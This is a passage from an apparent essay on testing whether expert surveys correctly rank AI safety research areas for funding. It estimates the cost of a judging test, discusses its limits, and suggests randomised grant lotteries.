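If the higher-scored area won 29 of the 38 pairs, or 76%, the 95% range would run from about 61% to 87%. That range would rule out pure luck but not show whether the experts were excellent or only fairly good. If counting papers did just as well, a funder would have learned little from the survey that they couldn't have quickly looked up.

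If each file takes ten hours and each judge spends an hour on a pair, the test would take 836 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, it would cost about $125,000, just over 1% of the $10 million that the survey's respondents imagined spending on a single area.

The test would be a poor measure of importance, since a disaster that did not happen leaves nothing to count. Judges could review serious AI incidents since 2025 and note which areas' tools would have prevented or limited each one, though this would miss dangers that have not yet caused an incident. The test also would not fully separate good forecasts from the effect of funding, because an area that attracts ten times the funding may also attract better people.

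A funder could solve that last problem in advance with a lottery like the Volkswagen Foundation's. If it awarded some grants at random to projects from the top, middle and bottom of its ranked list, it could later compare what each group achieved with similar sums. Some of that money would probably go to weaker projects, but the funder needs results from low-scoring projects to learn whether they deserved their scores.
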